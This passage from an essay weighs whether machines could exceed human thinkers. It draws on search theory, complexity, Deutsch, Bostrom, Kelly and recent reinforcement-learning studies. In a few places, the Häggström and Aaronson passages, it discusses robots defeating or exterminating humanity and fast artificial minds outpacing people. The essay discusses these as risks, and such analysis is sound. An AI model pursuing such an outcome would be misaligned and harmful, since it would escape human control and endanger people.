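Everything therefore depends on l, the length of the solution, which varies with the language in which the searcher writes programs. A searcher that learns new concepts can write the same solution more briefly.

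Suppose a language has 32 symbols, of which 31 stand for basic operations and one is unused. Each symbol takes 5 bits, so a solution made of ten operations takes 50 bits. Suppose also that five of those operations, in the same order, solve an easier problem. A system that has solved the easier problem can assign the unused symbol to that five-step routine. The harder solution then needs only six symbols, or 30 bits, and the search is about a million (2²⁰) times faster.

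| Search | Bits | Candidates | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, without the new concept | 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| Easier problem, which yields the concept | 25 | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 0.03 seconds |
| Hard problem, with the new concept | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1.1 seconds |

Even counting the time it took to learn the concept, the system finishes in just over a second. But it needed the easier problem, which had to have something in common with the harder one.

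Ray Solomonoff had worked out much of this by the 1980s. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1986) describes a search that takes fewer than 2t/p steps, where t is the time needed to produce and test the solution and p is the probability the searcher assigns to it beforehand. He proposed raising p by giving short codes to sequences of operations that come up often. He remarked that Newton's laws were much easier to find from Kepler's summary of the data than they would have been from the raw observations. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, reports that he called the ratio t/p the "conceptual jump size". In the example above, the new concept reduces the jump size from 2⁵⁰ to 2³⁰.

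*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a program that alternates between solving problems and adding reusable concepts to a library, so that later concepts build on earlier ones. A bigger library makes solutions shorter but gives the program more options at each step, so the program also trains a neural network to suggest which ones to try.

Such gains have a limit. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves that when a search learns about a candidate only from its score, each bit of built-in structure removes at most one bit of search, under certain conditions. The five-step routine takes 25 bits to define and saves 20, which is within this limit. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) derive a similar limit for learning from data. The greatest possible speed-up is 2 to the power of the number of bits that the data and the solution share, so a million-fold speed-up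 needs about 20 shared bits.

These results allow vast differences between minds that all use generate and test. A searcher with 100 bits of relevant knowledge could be 10³⁰ times faster than one that lacks it. Aaronson writes that such gaps in complexity theory are so wide that people have to treat them as differences in quality, like the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Deutsch can reply that the faster searcher has more knowledge, not a better process, and that people could learn the same concepts. That may be right, but then the claim that no better process exists is much weaker than it sounds, because it still allows one mind to be vastly faster than another.

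### Working the answer out

A process can sometimes beat generate and test without guessing at the answer. Silva builds problems in which hidden binary digits determine an output, and a guess scores nothing unless every digit is right. In a simplified version, a program starts with 5 and, for each hidden digit, doubles the number and subtracts the digit. With the digits 1, 0 and 1, it gets 9, then 18, then 35.

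Someone who sees only scores has to try the eight combinations one by one. With 30 digits, that would take about 537 million tries on average. But someone who knows how the program works can calculate the digits from the output. Without the subtractions, three doublings would have turned 5 into 40. The output is 35, which is 5 less, and 5 in binary is 101, so the hidden digits are 1, 0 and 1.

A follower of Popper would say that someone first had to guess how the program works. The trick is also useless on a different kind of program, and Silva proves that this weakness is widespread if, as cryptographers assume, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In that case, for every fast method there is a family of problems that all have short, fast solutions, and the method misses almost all of them. So a fast method that always works probably doesn't exist. A better process could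 still exist for most problems people care about.

### Problems that nobody can check by machine

Levin's theorem covers only problems with a quick test for right answers, and much of science has no such test. Suppose a program in 1900 had accepted any law of gravity that predicted the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. It would have accepted Hall's change to the exponent in Newton's law, which explains nothing. Nobody has a program that checks whether an explanation is hard to vary.

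Solomonoff thought that finding the best physical laws for a set of data in limited time was a search problem like any other. He recognised that someone must first choose how to measure a theory's fit, and he looked to his own theory of probability for that measure. It rewards short descriptions, which aren't always explanations. Achille and Soatto likewise restrict their results to tasks with a known checker, and acknowledge that most real problems lack one.

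Tests can also be slow, and the time t in Levin's formula includes the time to check an answer. If a chemist needs a day to make and test each candidate drug, finding a solution of 10 bits takes up to three years, and finding one of 30 bits takes up to three million. Chemists avoid this because they know enough to leave nearly all the candidates untested. In such fields most of the intelligence goes into choosing what to try, and a guarantee that a search is "optimal up to a constant" helps very little.

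### The leap from evolution to thought

Deutsch has described how human explanation overtook evolution by crossing gaps that evolution can't. An observer who had seen only evolution might have wrongly argued that variation and selection was the only possible source of knowledge. Perhaps some other process surpasses human thought in the same way.

Universalists reply that a leap to universality can happen only once. Evolution had a limited range, so a process with a wider range was possible. In his conversation with Naval, Deutsch explained that people are universal in the sense that "we can get to any idea" and criticise it. No process could have a wider range than one that can already get to any idea, just as no later computer could run a program that the first universal computer couldn't.

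If people are universal in this sense, the reply is correct about range, but power also depends on efficiency. Deutsch's universal quantum computer can compute only the same functions as Turing's machine. Yet in 1994 Peter Shor found a way for quantum computers to factor large numbers in far fewer steps than any published method needs on an ordinary computer. Nobody who knew only that Turing's machine was universal could have ruled out this second leap. Deutsch's own work helped make it possible.

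The precedent is also a problem for the idea that people could run any better process themselves. Evolution produced brains, and brains produce explanations, so in a sense evolution has been "running" human thought, yet nobody concludes that evolution is as powerful as thought. Deutsch could point out that people would adopt a new process deliberately, because they understood its advantages, while evolution has no understanding. That difference is real, but it concerns how the better process came about and doesn't make the older process any more powerful.

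### What could count against the claim?

Deutsch doesn't claim to have proved any of this. In the same conversation with Naval, Brett Hall told Deutsch that a journalist had quoted him as saying "Popper proves AI can't be super intelligent". Deutsch denied it, and said that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, because "You can't prove something about something that you can't define." Likewise, nobody can prove that conjecture and criticism is the best possible process without defining it exactly.

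Some observations could still be evidence for or against the claim that people are universal explainers. If machines made thousands of discoveries and people could understand every one after some study, the claim would be more plausible, although the next discovery might be an exception. If instead one machine could teach a theory to another in a few pages, but no person could pass the same tests of understanding after decades of study with every available aid, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Each new theory of this kind would make it less convincing to reply that people only need more time.

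It is harder to say what would be evidence of a better process. An engineer might find a system that regularly produced correct new explanations at the first attempt, with no sign that it had tried any others. But a defender of Deutsch could reply that the conjecture and criticism had happened during training, or in a part of the network the engineer hadn't examined.

That reply is easy to make because "conjecture and criticism" can describe very different processes. Patel called the cat's jumping at a door handle a "classic cycle of conjecture and refutation", but Deutsch wouldn't accept the cat as creative. Deutsch (2019) writes that all new knowledge comes from "creative criticism, interleaved with creative conjecture". The word "creative" excludes the cat, and presumably universal search as well. But if a conjecture counts as creative whenever it leads to a new explanation, any process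 that succeeded would qualify, and the claim that nothing could be better would be empty. Without the word "creative", the phrase covers evolution, universal search and Einstein's thinking, which differ in power about as much as any processes could.

A more useful definition would exclude some ways of getting answers. Conjecture and criticism might mean proposing an answer before knowing whether it is right, then comparing it with other ideas and rejecting it if it fails. Subtracting 35 from 40 to read off the hidden digits wouldn't count, so people do get some answers in another way. The claim would then have to be that no method of working answers out could ever replace guessing altogether.

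There is a good argument that even a more powerful process would have to rely on conjecture. Grace Solomonoff notes that for any computable system there are regularities it will never consider, even in an infinite time. No fixed method can therefore make every discovery, and anyone who goes beyond the methods they have must try something without knowing whether it will work. If brains are computers, the same limit applies to people. This is a problem for the view that people can reach any idea, though Deutsch doesn't think that understanding requires prediction. Machines would have to guess too, but they might be far better at it than people.

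## How far could machines outdo humans without a better process?

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted that people would build superhuman minds, after which "the human era will be over". Deutsch answers in *The Beginning of Infinity* that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". He expects only further automation, which would let the existing kind of human thinking run faster and with more working memory, and would leave the routine parts to machines that don't think. He also expects people to get add-ons for their brains. He concludes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal".

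Deutsch accepts here that machines could have more speed and memory than people, but he doesn't say how much more. An engineer could agree with the whole passage and still hope to build a machine that thinks a million times faster than its designers. Even if machines can create knowledge only as people do, they might be so much more efficient that it would make little practical difference that people could create the same knowledge.

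### A thousand people or one fast mind

Elliot Temple, who commented on drafts of Deutsch's book, estimates that an artificial mind with 1,000 times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as 1,000 people working on the same thing. A reader quoted this estimate to the mathematician Olle Häggström in the comments under *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (Häggström, 2022). It sounds reassuring, since many companies and universities employ more than 1,000 people.

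The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the work can be divided. Einstein spent about eight years on general relativity, and many of his steps depended on earlier ones. A mind that did the same thinking 1,000 times faster would finish in about three days, but a thousand physicists couldn't, because most of them would be waiting for someone else's result. Deutsch agrees that extra thinking is worth more in series than in parallel, as he told Joel Hellermark and Gustav Söderström in a 2025 interview for the podcast Strange Loop.

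One fast mind lacks the variety of backgrounds that a thousand people have. Deutsch thinks a billion copies of one artificial mind would for this reason be worth little more than a single copy, since they would all have the same ideas and want the same job. He appeals to the economic law of comparative advantage, by which people gain from trading with those who differ from them. He also doubts that a machine mind would want to copy itself, since it would be a person with property and would have to share that property with its copies.

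The economic argument is weaker than he suggests. If a hospital could copy its best surgeon, each copy might earn less than the original did, but far more patients would get a good operation. Copies of a mathematician could also work on different problems, and after a year their different experiences would give them some different ideas.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways of exceeding human intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them as follows:

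- **Speed superintelligence** can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at tasks that can be divided into parts.
- **Quality superintelligence** can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks they can do.

Bostrom thinks digital minds could have large advantages of the first two kinds. Their components could be ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster, and people could copy the programs as often as they liked. Component speed doesn't translate directly into speed of thought, because a chip may need thousands of operations to do what one neuron does in a single step.

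Universality doesn't exclude speed superintelligence, which Deutsch describes when he allows faster thinking with more memory, or collective superintelligence, since people already form collectives. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence only requires tasks that people can't do in practice, though it sounds like the "superhuman mind as such" that Deutsch rejects, and Bostrom compares it to the difference between humans and other animals. As an earlier example showed, one extra concept can make a search a million times shorter on the same hardware. A mind with many such concepts would meet Bostrom's definition, even if people could eventually learn them all.

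Bostrom also says that the three kinds differ only in "direct reach", what each can do as it stands. Their "indirect reach" is the same, because each could eventually build the others. He accepts that a person could work through any computation by hand, very slowly. So he and Deutsch disagree less about range than one might expect. The universality argument, if it succeeds, rules out only a mind with ideas that no person could ever understand.

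The difference between thinking faster and having more thinkers may be larger than Temple's estimate allows. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much, so the total number of advances stayed roughly the same. Goetz blames limited attention, since each scientist can read only so many papers. If that is right, a thousand extra scientists would add little, but a mind that read 1,000 times faster could keep up with everyone's work.

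Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had run out. The first experiments on the material were simple enough for many people to do, and they won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfect sheets and destroying the surface they had been built on. A faster mind would face the same harder problems. Goetz's count was informal, and what people call "significant" may depend on how much attention they have, so the count can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

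### Computable but out of reach

The universality argument is about what minds could do with unlimited time. Computational complexity theory is about how much time they would need.

Šekrst and Skansi give the example of 400 philosophers who apply to a conference with room for 100, where the organiser has a list of pairs who refuse to attend together. Anyone can check a proposed guest list by comparing its 4,950 pairs with the organiser's list. Finding a guest list that works may be much harder, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 100 people from 400. (Šekrst and Skansi give a far smaller number, apparently by mistake.) A computer that tested a billion billion guest lists a second would need about 5 × 10⁶⁰ times the age of the universe to try them all.

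A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof that a computer can check in a number of steps limited in the same way. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P. The general form of the conference problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it, which nobody has found, would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

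The growth rate determines how much a faster mind gains. Suppose a computer can just solve a problem of size 100 in a day.

| Steps needed | Largest size today | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| n² | 100 | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 110 | 120 |

When the work doubles with each additional item, a thousandfold speedup lets a machine handle only about ten more items. A better method helps far more. If the proof-finding machine in Gödel's 1956 letter took n² steps to find a proof of n symbols, it would need a million steps for a proof of 1,000 symbols. Trying every string of 1,000 binary symbols would take about 10³⁰¹ steps. Gödel pointed out that with such a machine, a mathematician could choose a very large n, and if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about the problem.

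Aaronson illustrates how little it means to call a task computable. Suppose that no judge would need more than 10²⁰ bits of conversation to decide whether the other party was a person. A program could then pass as human by looking up a suitable reply in a table of every possible conversation up to that length. The table is finite, so the task is computable, but the table wouldn't fit in the observable universe. The interesting question is whether a reasonably small and fast program could do the same.

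A similar distinction applies to explanations. A theory that people could reach only after 10³⁰⁰ guesses would be within their range as defined here, but they would never find it. A machine with better ideas to start from might find it after a million guesses and explain it to them in an afternoon.

### Does complexity put a ceiling on machines?

Machines face these limits too, so some writers have concluded that machines can't get far ahead of people. The main example given by the technologist Ramez Naam, whom *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but chemists still find it hard to simulate molecules because the computation required grows so steeply with the size of the molecule.

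Naam suggested that designing minds might be like this. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, he wrote, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. The figure follows if the machine does twice the team's work in the same time. It could then design a mind √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, and 1.41 is about 70 per cent of 2.

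Gwern replies that the machine could copy itself with almost no effort, which would give it an equally intelligent successor, and then work on improving the copy. Suppose that reaching level I takes I² team-years of work in total, and that a machine at level I does the work of I teams. Getting from level 1 to level 2 takes 3 more team-years, which the machine completes in two years as it improves. Getting from level 2 to level 3 takes 5 more, but also two years, because the machine now works faster. After 20 years, it would be at level 11. On these assumptions, the machine keeps improving at a steady rate, without an explosion or a ceiling.

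Gwern reconstructs the more general argument that intelligent machines won't change much, and thinks nearly every step is weak. The argument is that most important problems are intractable, so the best thinker can solve only slightly larger ones than anyone else. Solving slightly larger problems would bring slightly larger rewards, which would have small effects in the long run.

Intractability usually concerns exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. By 2007, people had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible, and a delivery company rarely needs to eliminate that difference. People can also change the problem, for instance by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor to guide a robot that sees badly. Even where two thinkers face the same growth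 rate, one may have better code or far more computers. The table above shows that this can be a large advantage for a problem that grows as n².

Slightly better performance can also bring much larger rewards. Chess players have ratings, from which one can calculate a player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, while the best program in 2016, Komodo, was rated 3358. The formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in each game against him. If there were no draws, it would win about 499 out of 500 five-game matches. This calculation is rough, because programs and people are rated in separate competitions and top players draw many games. But a small advantage on each move does become a large one over a game, and a larger one over a match.

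In a long project where one serious mistake is enough to ruin everything, a lower error rate can greatly improve the chance of success. With a 2 per cent chance of such a mistake at each of 100 steps, the project succeeds 13 per cent of the time. Halving the chance of a mistake to 1 per cent raises that to 37 per cent. Over 500 steps, a worker with the 1 per cent error rate is about 160 times as likely to succeed as one with the 2 per cent rate.

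A billion copies of a machine may have large effects even if one copy has small effects. Gwern points out that a world champion at the board game Go emerges from millions of children after at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. Gwern also quotes Aaronson, who argues that robots could defeat humanity with imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, even if they couldn't solve every NP problem quickly.

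These replies show that complexity theory doesn't guarantee a small advantage, but they don't show that the advantage would be large. In some fields the returns are small. For example, if the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more accurate extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days. How far machines could outdo people has to be worked out separately for each field.

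### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Researchers also spend time waiting for results. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which six are thinking and four are laboratory work that nobody can speed up. If a machine did the thinking instantly, the project would still take four years, so it would be 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a fraction f of the work can't be hurried and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

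1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. Thinking faster soon stops helping:

| Share that can't be hurried | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Deutsch told Hellermark and Söderström that a pure mathematician who thinks ten times as fast gets ten times as much done, but an astronomer whose satellite needs three years to collect data must wait three years however fast the hardware is.

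The writer Kevin Kelly makes a sharper version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on The Technium. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data. New experiments on living things take months or years, since nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He adds that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

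The history of Mercury's orbit counts against that last claim. Newcomb published his figure for the anomaly in 1882, and Einstein explained it in 1915 without needing a new measurement of Mercury. Other discoveries helped him, especially about light and electricity, but much of what was missing was an idea. Nobody knows how many undiscovered explanations today's data would already support. But physicists had to wait until the solar eclipse of 1919 to test another of Einstein's predictions, that the sun bends starlight.

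A better thinker may also need fewer experiments. Suppose a machine has broken down, and any one of 16 parts could be at fault. An engineer who tests them one at a time may need 15 tests. If several parts can be tested together, the engineer can test half of them, then half of those that could still be at fault, and so on, and find the faulty part in four tests. If each test takes a month, this plan saves 11 months even though no test runs any faster. In the ten-year project, cutting the laboratory work from four years to one would raise the greatest possible speed-up from 2.5 to 10.

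More money can also save time by letting a laboratory run 100 experiments at once instead of one after another, unless each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Kelly anticipates the objection that machines will use simulations instead. He replies that a simulation can run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and that researchers must then test it against the real process, which can't be sped up. He is right about the testing, but researchers with a good explanation often know what they can safely leave out. Astronomers who calculate the future orbits of the planets ignore the planets' weather, colour and chemistry, and can simulate millions of years in days. Biologists have few theories that good, so they must do more of their work on actual cells. Kelly expects AI to speed up science significantly and denies only that progress will be instant.

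### Losing to Magnus Carlsen

Häggström thinks Deutsch's talk of equality misses what people are worried about. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), he writes that Deutsch has fallen in love with his own abstractions. Even if humans can understand everything, they have many weaknesses now, and nothing in Deutsch's theory rules out robots that could exterminate them. Such a difference in military power would certainly be an "important sense" in which humans and robots weren't equal.

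In the comments under his blog post, Häggström put the objection more simply. If being a universal explainer meant that people couldn't lose to an army of robots, it would also mean that he couldn't lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess. By the rating formula, a good club player rated 1,800 could expect to score about 0.2 per cent against Carlsen at his peak. Carlsen could explain his winning moves afterwards, and the loser would probably understand them. With unlimited time and paper, the loser could even have worked out the perfect reply to every move, because chess is finite, but the time limit in a real game is far too short for that.

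The reader who had quoted Temple correctly objected that Deutsch never said robots couldn't wipe people out. Deutsch told Hellermark and Söderström that people can make errors of any size, including ones that destroy their whole culture. He argues against the possibility of minds we couldn't understand, and the Carlsen example doesn't count against that argument. But he also wrote that humans and AIs would be equal "in every important sense", which is much harder to defend, because whether someone can defeat you is important even if you could eventually have understood how they did it.

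### Could people use the same hardware?

In response to worries about speed, Deutsch told Patel that people can use the faster hardware too. He made the same argument to Hellermark and Söderström, saying that a fast artificial mind is one with a fast computer, which a human can also have.

People can already use computers to work faster. Deutsch estimates that language models let him write about twice as fast. But Amdahl's law limits the gain. If a person's own thinking makes up a tenth of the work and continues at its old pace, the person and the computer together can never be more than ten times as fast as the person alone. An artificial mind wouldn't have that slow tenth. The person could hand over that tenth too, but then the computer would be doing all the thinking. Gwern says something similar had happened in chess and Go by 2018, when a person working with a program no longer played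 better than the program alone.

The other way is to speed up the person's own thinking. An add-on can give a brain more memory, but the neurons would still fire at their usual rate. To think 1,000 times faster, a person would need to replace most of the brain with something quicker or copy it into software. If the physical Church–Turing principle is true, this is possible, but nobody knows how to do it.

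The delay could matter a lot. Suppose people began speeding up their brains with implants five years after the first artificial minds started thinking 1,000 times faster than humans. By then each of those minds would have had the equivalent of 5,000 years to think, roughly as long as people have been writing. They could help design the implants but not speed up the safety trials, because doctors would have to wait three years to learn how an implant affects a patient after three years. If the first artificial minds were slow and expensive, and improved over decades, people might keep up. Deutsch's answer works if progress is gradual, but he doesn't give a reason to expect that it will be.

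Cost is the other difficulty. Running another copy of an artificial mind requires another computer and the electricity to power it. Producing another augmented human requires raising and educating a child for about 20 years, then paying for the operation and the computer. On Deutsch's own account, artificial minds would be people who owned their computers and paid for the resources they used. The fastest thinkers would probably earn the most, and they could spend the money on becoming faster. A government could prevent this by giving everyone an equal share of computing power, but it would have to act while slower thinkers still had some influence over it.

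## Can a machine produce ideas that are both new and good?

A machine can outdo people at research only if some of its ideas are both new and good, no matter how fast it thinks. People doubted that machines could produce such ideas even before electronic computers existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

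Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out that she had only Babbage's design to go by, and that other machines might not share its limits. He then considered a stronger objection, that no machine can ever do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't come from what they were taught or from well-known general principles. He also rejected the claim that machines never surprise us. They often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. Someone can know all of a program's rules without knowing everything that follows from them.

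Turing also proposed building a machine that learns as a child does, and he expected that its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Language models are roughly like this. Engineers write the training procedure but couldn't write down the steps by which a model translates a poem.

Surprise is a low standard, though, since a program with a bug can be surprising too. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), required a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable. She also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas nobody has had before. A pupil who independently works out a known proof has been creative but hasn't added to human knowledge.

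### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden described three ways of reaching such ideas:

- **Combinational creativity** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Physicists did this when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
- **Exploratory creativity** finds new possibilities within an accepted set of rules, as when a chess player discovers a strong opening move that nobody has tried.
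- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. In 1865 the chemist August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had been thinking of carbon skeletons as open chains, and no open chain accounted for the way benzene behaves.

Machines have clearly produced ideas of the exploratory kind. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play its 37th move in the second game about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. The move was new, surprising and valuable, and it was made within the existing rules of Go.

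Boden predicted in 1998 that AI researchers would find it harder to make programs evaluate new ideas than generate them. Nearly three decades later, one of the field's best-known researchers made this difficulty with evaluation his main criticism of generative AI.

### Sutton on novelty and evaluation

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to favour those that earn reward. In his June 2026 speech "AI Creativity and Discovery", he argued that discovery takes variation, evaluation and selective retention. Campbell described creative thought in similar terms, and Sutton finds all three steps in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning.

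The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that Sutton is criticising ordinary generative models, which learn from examples to produce similar text or images and don't evaluate their own output as they run. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* describes the dilemma he sees. Output that stays close to the examples is good because the examples were good, but it isn't new. Chance can lead the model to produce something new, but then there is no reason for it to be good. Sutton compares this to an old joke about a paper whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good. A good new idea might still appear by chance, but the model wouldn't recognise it, so it "flickers away and is lost".

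The dilemma is too simple, because a network that has learned only from examples can make correct predictions about cases nobody has seen. AlphaFold learned mainly from protein shapes measured in laboratories, then predicted the shapes of many unmeasured proteins, often accurately. Sutton's point about recognition is stronger, because although AlphaFold can attach a confidence score to a prediction, somebody has to compare the prediction with a real protein to find out whether it is correct.

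Oddly, Sutton's own list of systems capable of true discovery includes AlphaFold. The others are AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, the theorem prover AlphaProof, the racing-game driver GT Sophy and the programming agent Claude Code. The Context adds AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs by generate and test. All of them except AlphaFold have an evaluator that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the result of a game, a proof checker or whether a program runs.

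Claude Code is a language model with access to tools, so readers on the forum Hacker News complained that Sutton had undermined his own argument. Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation, and run them in a loop where they write a program, see it fail and try again. So Sutton's criticism holds at most for a model that has only learned to imitate and works without tools.

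It might still have some force as a complaint about retention. In the September 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarizes Sutton's wider view as the claim that language models can't learn on the job. An agent can save a useful program or a page of notes and reread it later, which is a kind of retention. But its weights normally don't change after training, so it doesn't get better at having ideas the way a scientist does after ten years in a field.

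Another commenter sided with Sutton against the critics, arguing that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already have given. If so, it provides an evaluator during training but adds very little that is new. Researchers have been testing this claim since 2025.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

In the experiments, a language model makes several attempts at a problem, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the successful attempts likelier and the failures less likely. The usual measure of what a model can do is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

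pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise the score for one attempt and lower the score for many. Suppose a test has only two problems (the figures are invented):

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 60% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 5.5% | 30% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the original, or "base", model could solve given enough attempts.

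*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several families of models. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when both had few attempts, but fewer when both had many. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. To check whether the base models were guessing answers by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes on an easier test. For 24 of 25 problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. They concluded that training had made the models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason.

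The arithmetic of training helps to explain this. In a common method, each attempt gets a reward r of 1 or 0, and the size of the adjustment depends on

(r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A solution that turns up once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing among eight, so the model usually learns nothing from the problems that most need a new idea.

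One way round this is to train for longer and on less familiar tasks. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training let a model solve puzzles on which its base model did badly. Sun, Cao and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They invented a new programming notation for a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes, so the model couldn't have seen any solutions in its training data. In one family of puzzles, the base model solved none in 128 attempts.

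Ordinary training on those puzzles produced no improvement, because every attempt failed. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then after about 100 steps went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For another 450 steps the model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Then it suddenly found the strategy, and by the end it could solve the whole family. This is hard to describe as making old answers more likely. But it depended on people finding a way to reward partly correct programs, and the same method failed completely on a harder family of puzzles.

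### The dispute in 2026

Newer experiments suggest that both sides were measuring a real effect. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the total fell. Most of this loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average success on two tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent with 256. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and penalising the wrong answers, raised the score for 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests.

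In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then used reinforcement learning on the rare ones. The network's coverage improved at first, then declined as it forgot the common digits. When a language model has had little training in a subject, it has little to forget, so the gains show up. In mathematics, where it has had a lot of training, forgetting can hide them. An earlier controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), is consistent with this explanation. It found real gains at 128 attempts only when earlier training had left room for them and the tasks were hard but not out of reach.

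Help from a stronger model makes a larger difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. Each round began with 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of the models' ability, followed by reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the trained models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems than their base versions, while models given ordinary reinforcement learning solved about half a point fewer. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that ordinary training raised one small model's score from 57.8 to 60.0 per cent, while training with a teacher raised it to 70.0. However, the teacher could already supply the missing idea, and researchers at the frontier of a science have no such teacher.

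*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the sceptical side, arguing that, without outside exploration, reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or destroy what the base model already contains. In one sense this must be true, because a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, however small. With unlimited attempts it could produce any text, like the program that prints every string of 1,000 characters. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this. Their test therefore compares models' efficiency over a generous number of attempts, and can't establish what is in a model's range. Training that raises the chance of a good idea from one in a trillion to one in ten may only "reweight" what was there, but nobody would have seen the idea without it.

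### Better guesses or better criticism?

Two late 2026 papers looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes within a solution. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a base model and its trained version on 120 problems from a hard American mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0 per cent of them per attempt and the trained version 19.3 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models' preferred next words differed. This replaced only about 4 per cent of the text but recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement.

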